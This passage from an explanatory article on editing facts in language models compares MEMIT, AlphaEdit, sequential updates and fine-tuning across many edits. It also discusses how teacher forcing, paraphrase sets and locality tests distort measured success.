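The researchers instead blame the way changes accumulate. When MEMIT makes its 500th edit, its formula protects the original facts but not the 499 earlier edits. AlphaEdit also protects earlier edits, which delays the problem. Under some assumptions about the keys and the required changes, the researchers prove that the size of the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits with MEMIT, but at most logarithmically with AlphaEdit. These are worst-case limits, but the measured weights also grew more with MEMIT than with AlphaEdit.

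Their own method gives the same result as a batch after every edit. It calculates each new key $k_{j+1}$ and value $v_{j+1}$ from the original model and then updates the current matrix $W_j$. With some rearrangement, the update is

$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \lambda\,(v_{j+1} - W_jk_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the importance of new facts, and $A_{j+1}$ takes the place of $C$ but also includes the keys of all the edits so far. The part in brackets is the gap between the desired value and what the already edited matrix returns, so the method corrects only the remaining error. It matches batch editing exactly only if changes in one layer don't affect the keys and values in the next.

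In Qwen3 8B, this method kept 98.8% of the CounterFact edits after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5% between those points. The proven limit on weight growth still allows the weights to change, and the norm of the first edited layer grew from 170 to 212.

Yang and colleagues report a much better result for AlphaEdit. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer 94% of the time. But they let each method make several edits per step, so the weights probably changed far fewer times than in the one-at-a-time test. Under the same conditions, AlphaEdit's success rate was 32% in Qwen2.5 7B and 7% in Mistral 7B. These models are nearly the same size as Llama, so how many edits a model can absorb depends on much more than its parameter count.

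Fine-tuning also works less well when the model learns new facts one at a time. Yang and colleagues divided 1,000 ZsRE facts into five groups and trained Llama 3 8B on each fact until it had learned it fully before moving to the next. After the last fact, the model gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. When it instead went through all the facts five times, it gave the new answer for 97% to 99% of each group. Earlier studies had used the one-at-a-time procedure, which helps explain why researchers considered fine-tuning a poor editing method.

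With repeated passes, Qwen2.5 72B learned 100,000 ZsRE facts with 99.8% accuracy, but it answered only 57.6% of the paraphrased questions correctly. Its general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. This procedure is closer to batch editing than to making separate edits one after another. When new facts keep arriving, the researchers suggest fine-tuning again on the old and new facts together.

A method can also handle many edits without storing them in the original model. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, tested up to 10,000 edits in one batch. For each question, a separate network generates the weights of one additional neuron, and another network determines whether the question needs it. The first network's weights store the new facts, so the method's success shows almost nothing about where the language model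 stores its own.

### How the test affects the result

Many studies measure an edit's success with teacher forcing. If the new answer is "Bandar Seri Begawan", the tester supplies "Bandar" and checks whether the model predicts "Seri", then supplies both and checks for "Begawan". A model that would have started with a different city can still get most of the tokens right. The tester also sets the answer's length, so the model doesn't have to stop in the right place.

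*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by several of the researchers who later studied fine-tuning, tested edited models by having them write their answers freely. Single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with roughly 97% in earlier work. The fine-tuning results for Qwen2.5 come from free generation, which is a more demanding test than the ones that produced the older near-perfect scores.

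An edited model might give the new answer only when it sees the exact wording of the original prompt. Paraphrases test for this, but not all of them rephrase the question. CounterFact's paraphrases often put unrelated text in front of the original prompt. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use similar random openings when they calculate an edit, which gives them an advantage on these paraphrases. When Yang and colleagues added such openings to their fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on CounterFact's paraphrases rose from 12% to 45%. The location of the edit hadn't changed, so these scores alone can't show that one location is better than another.

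If Entebbe became Uganda's capital, other answers would have to change too, such as the answer to "Which country has Entebbe as its capital?" ROME changes the output for the key "Uganda", so it has no direct effect on a question that mentions only Entebbe. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *MQuAKE* that edited models could recall the new facts but mostly failed on questions that combined them with other facts. An edit can therefore change one answer without changing everything the model stores about the subject.

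Tests of locality, also called specificity, check whether unrelated facts stayed the same after an edit. They usually compare the edited model's answers with an answer key, which causes problems if the original model didn't agree with the key. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 of the ZsRE questions used for these tests. The unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the key on only 33% of them, as judged by another language model based on meaning.

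Even on these questions, every token of the official answer was the model's top prediction only 0.5% of the time, because the model's answers tended to be worded differently. Scoring each token separately with teacher forcing gave 40.6% on questions where the model's answer agreed with the key and 37.6% where it didn't. Because this locality score hardly depends on whether the model could answer correctly before an edit, it can't reliably show whether the edit damaged the stored fact.

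CounterFact's locality test has the opposite weakness and can miss real damage. Suppose an edit changes one person's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT) to MIT. The model is then prompted for the employer of another person who works at IIT. It passes if it still gives IIT a higher probability than MIT, even if it now names a third university.

Wan and colleagues instead count how often the edited model gives the same answer as before, whether or not that answer was right. Liu, Xu and colleagues compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the edit. If an edit to Uganda's capital lowered the probability of "Nairobi" as Kenya's capital from 80% to 45%, the model would still answer correctly and pass the older tests, but this comparison would detect the change.
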